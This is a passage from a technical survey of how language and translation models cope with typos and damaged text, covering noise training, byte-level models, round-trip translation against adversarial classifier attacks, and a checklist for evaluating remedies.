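Selective reasoning did, however, use about 37% fewer output tokens than constant reasoning. Lee and Lee tested whether the classifier chose the right questions by comparing its choices with an equal number chosen at random. They used 7,311 questions that all four models had answered correctly in their clean form. The classifier's advantage was close to zero at the lowest typo rate and between 0.8 and 2.3 points at the highest. The method requires access to a model's hidden states, so it doesn't work with models available only through an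 online service.

### Training on damaged text

Training on damaged text teaches a model to connect misspellings with the intended words, but this training may work only for errors like those in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk trained the same small translation system on different versions of its German training text. The table gives BLEU scores on the 100-point scale for several kinds of test text.

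| Training text | Clean | Letters swapped | Letters shuffled | Nearby keys | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Shuffled letters | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Nearby keys | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on shuffled letters also prepared the system for swapped ones, but not for wrong keys or human errors. Training on the mixture gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. The high scores on human errors may be somewhat inflated, because some of the same misspellings appeared in both the training and test text. None of the artificial noise removed letters, so these results don't show how well training on other errors prepares a model for deletion.

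*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that training on one kind of noise can also make a model less sensitive to another. Training with either character noise or word noise reduced sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. That score measures changes in a model's predictions, so it doesn't show whether accuracy improved.

Large models may now need less special training on noisy text. Peters and Martins estimated how many COMET points four translation systems would lose if every word had an error. These are their results for English into German.

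| System | Clean score | Loss, missing letters | Loss, swapped letters | Loss, nearby keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS, one language pair | 84.6 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| NLLB, 202 languages | 87.8 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| TowerInstruct, a language model | 88.2 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5, a language model | 88.5 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 8.2 |

The clean scores differ by only 4 points, but the losses from missing letters differ by more than 60. NLLB and TowerInstruct had no training designed to make them robust, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-3.5 was trained. Size alone does not explain the difference, because NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters handled swapped letters about as well as the 3.3-billion version, while M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion, did almost as badly as OPUS. The most plausible remaining explanation is the training data, which may have contained many ordinary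 misspellings, but the experiment did not test this.

### Models that read bytes or letters

Computers store each English letter as one byte, a number from 0 to 255. If a model reads bytes instead of tokens, deleting the "e" from "pens" removes one unit and leaves the other three unchanged. The model then avoids the unfamiliar tokens that deletion creates. The earlier token-splitting controls suggest that this should help weaker models most.

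*ByT5* (2021) compares a byte-level model, also called ByT5, with mT5, its token-based counterpart. When training had included random deletions, mT5 lost 10.2 points in one test and 24.0 in another. It lost 18.3 points in a test with deletions that were absent from training. ByT5 lost less in every case.

*MANTa* (2022) gives a less favourable result for unseen noise. It edited 5, 10 or 15% of the bytes in a text, and about a third of the edits were deletions. Without training on the noise, ByT5, the token-based T5 and MANTa's own model, which learns to group bytes, performed similarly. After training on it, the two byte-reading models adapted well, while T5's accuracy fell quickly. Reading bytes may therefore make it easier to learn from noise but give little protection without that training.

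Newer designs combine bytes into larger groups inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) tests robustness with five kinds of changes to the text, including deleting 10% of characters at random, repeating letters and capitalizing everything. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses the same changes to test H-Net, a model that learns where each group should begin and end. H-Net had the highest average accuracy among models trained with the same data and computation, all on clean text only. Its best version averaged 40.9% on the altered HellaSwag questions, where guessing scores 25%.

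*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports a smaller advantage on the same benchmark. Its model averaged 29.0% over clean and damaged text, compared with 27.7% for an ordinary transformer, and was not the best model on deletion. Both scores are close to guessing, so the difference is weak evidence of how much a capable model would gain.

Bytes are a poor match for Korean because a byte does not correspond to a jamo, a letter of the Korean alphabet. *KOMBO* (2026) instead builds syllables from their letters. Models that read letters or syllables lost accuracy gradually on a sentence-comparison task as typos rose to 40%, while models with larger tokens were highly vulnerable.

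The main drawback of reading bytes is the extra computation. The pens question has 76 bytes but only about 19 tokens, and a standard transformer compares every unit with all the earlier ones, so four times as many units require about 16 times as many comparisons. According to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026), byte-level models still struggle to match token-based models in training efficiency and accuracy. Grouping the bytes shortens the sequence that most of the model processes, and *Bolmo* (2025) claims that this can reduce running costs. Damaged text also slows token-based models. In the experiments by Peters and Martins, wrong keys in every word raised the number of GPT-3.5 tokens per English word from 1.24 to 2.23.

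### Round-trip translation as a repair

Round-trip translation can remove harmful edits because a translator tends to replace rare words and odd spellings with common ones. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) tested this on film reviews that six attack programs had altered to make a classifier misjudge whether they were positive or negative. They translated each altered review into Spanish, German or French and back. On average, over 66% of the reviews stopped fooling the classifier after translation through at least one of the three languages.

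That figure overstates the protection in practice, because a defender doesn't know in advance which language will work. With TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, about half of the altered reviews still fooled the classifier after a round trip through any single language. The 66% also covers only reviews that had fooled the classifier, so it doesn't show how many unaltered reviews the classifier would misclassify after a round trip.

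An attacker who expects the round trip can also include it in the search. Bhandari and Chen kept only edits that still fooled the classifier after translation. This reduced the number of successful attacks by about 30%, but the remaining ones always survived translation through the languages used in the search. Between 67 and 74% also survived translation through a language that the search had not used.

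A film review usually stays positive if a translator changes a few words, but changing a phrase like "half as many again" in a mathematics problem can change the answer. Translating damaged text is riskier because the translator has to guess the missing letters and then writes the guess in correct spelling. Peters and Martins found that as errors in the French source increased, NLLB and GPT-3.5 translated it less accurately but still produced fluent English. Fluent output therefore doesn't show that the text was repaired correctly. A low temperature and a strict prompt can limit further changes but can't restore the missing letters.

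### Round trips that select training examples

Round-trip translation can also help find sentences that a translation model translates badly, which can then be used to train it. However, a poor result after a round trip may come from the translator used on the way back. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second round trip to distinguish the model's errors from those of the other translator.

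Suppose x is an original Chinese sentence and x′ is the same sentence with some phrases replaced. Let R(x) stand for the text that returns after a round trip through English. The first calculation measures how much worse the altered sentence survives:

d₁ = [BLEU(x, R(x)) − BLEU(x′, R(x′))] / BLEU(x, R(x)).

The same calculation for English, d₂, compares the original English sentence with the model's translation of x′, each after a round trip through Chinese. The method keeps an example if d₁ is above one threshold and d₂ is below another. In the English–German experiments, both thresholds were 0.5.

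For instance, if BLEU falls from 0.60 to 0.24 on the first trip, d₁ is 0.6. If it falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 on the other trip, d₂ is 0.1, and the method keeps the example. The return translator evidently handles the English well, so the model under test is the more likely source of the error. If d₂ were also 0.6, the method would discard the example. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this rule also discards some genuine failures, because the tested model takes part in both trips.

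Language models create the altered sentences by filling in masked phrases. When one model changes "support" to "oppose" in the Chinese sentence, another makes the matching change in the English translation, so the pair remains a correct training example even though its meaning has changed.

Training on these pairs improved translation modestly. For Chinese to English, the average BLEU score rose from 42.7 to 43.5 on clean text and from 26.7 to 28.4 on text with missing words. For English social media text translated into French, the score rose from 35.0 to 36.4, while training on examples selected by a single round trip raised it to 35.7. The experiments removed whole words instead of characters and used small specialised translation models, so the benefit for current language models remains untested.

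### How to check a remedy

A remedy can improve the score on a familiar kind of damage but make the system worse overall. The following procedure compares the system with and without the remedy on the same questions.

1. **Measure clean accuracy.** Run the clean questions through the complete system and count how many a corrector changes. Include rare words and names, since a corrector may turn a correct "heath" into "health".
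2. **Use unseen kinds of damage.** If the remedy was developed on missing letters, also test swapped letters, wrong keys and real messages. Use new questions as well, so that the system can't restore them from memory.
3. **Include questions whose answer should change.** Damage these questions too, as in "twce as many", where an answer of 72 means that the system has restored the familiar version of the pens question. If 48 is missing altogether, a restored "48" is an error even though the final answer matches the original key.
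4. **Save every intermediate text.** A reader can then tell whether a wrong answer came from the restoration or from the model that answered.
5. **Compare systems at similar cost.** Record the time, the number of model calls and the tokens per question, including failed attempts. If a remedy uses step-by-step reasoning, compare it with the same amount of reasoning and no other remedy.
6. **Weigh the gain by how often damage occurs.** If a share s of real questions is damaged, the overall change in accuracy is

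s × gain on damaged questions − (1 − s) × loss on clean questions.

A corrector that gains 5 points on damaged questions and loses half a point on clean ones raises the overall score only if more than about 9% of questions are damaged. If the share is lower, the tester can apply the corrector only to questions that a detector flags, but then has to test the detector in the same way.
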